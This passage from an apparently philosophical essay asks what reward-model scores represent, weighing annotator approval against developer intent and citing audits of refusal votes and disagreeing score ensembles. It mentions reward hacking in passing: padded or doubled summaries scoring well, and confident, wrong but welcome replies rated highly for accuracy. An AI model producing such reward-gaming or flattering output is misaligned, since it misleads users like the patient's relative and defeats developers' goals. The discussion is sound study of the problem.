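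This change of role affects which of the three candidates fits best. A score is most naturally about annotators' choices when it serves as a prediction, because training compares it with those choices, and more naturally about what developers want the chatbot to do when it serves as an instruction. A high score for a padded summary could therefore be a false prediction, if annotators would dislike the summary, or a bad instruction, if they would like it but it would waste the reader's time.

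### Does a score have to be about anything?

A sceptic can say that a reward model needs to predict choices well but doesn't need to represent any value. Researchers can train the model and use it in reinforcement learning without interpreting its scores. Once they know which features raise a score and what a language model does in response, saying what the score represents seems to explain nothing more. The philosopher Frances Egan holds a comparable view of the mind. She thinks computational theories explain a capacity by the function a system computes, and that descriptions of what the system represents are a gloss theorists add for their own purposes.

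The audits give this reply some support. Movva and colleagues identified the votes against refusals and corrected much of the damage they caused, without deciding whether the scores represented safety, approval or anything else. Eisenstein and colleagues improved their results by averaging the scores of several networks, though those scores may not have represented anything in common.

But whether a model predicts well depends on which cases are counted. Eisenstein's 25 networks predicted familiar choices about equally well but disagreed about the unfamiliar responses that matter most in reinforcement learning. A developer could require good predictions on those responses too, and test this by collecting more choices. That would make annotators' approval the goal, including their approval of responses whose mistakes they miss. And in a hard choice, there may be no fact about what an annotator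 would choose until someone asks.

Sceptics can accept this, because designers can have a goal even if the score has no content. They can call the doubled summaries a failure because people wanted summaries, without a theory of what the score means. The question of content is harder to avoid when a company says a score measures something. If it tells the man whose father has cancer that its chatbot's reply scored highly for accuracy, he will take the score to be about accuracy. The company would then need evidence that the score falls when a reply is wrong, even if the reply is long, confident and what he hoped to hear.
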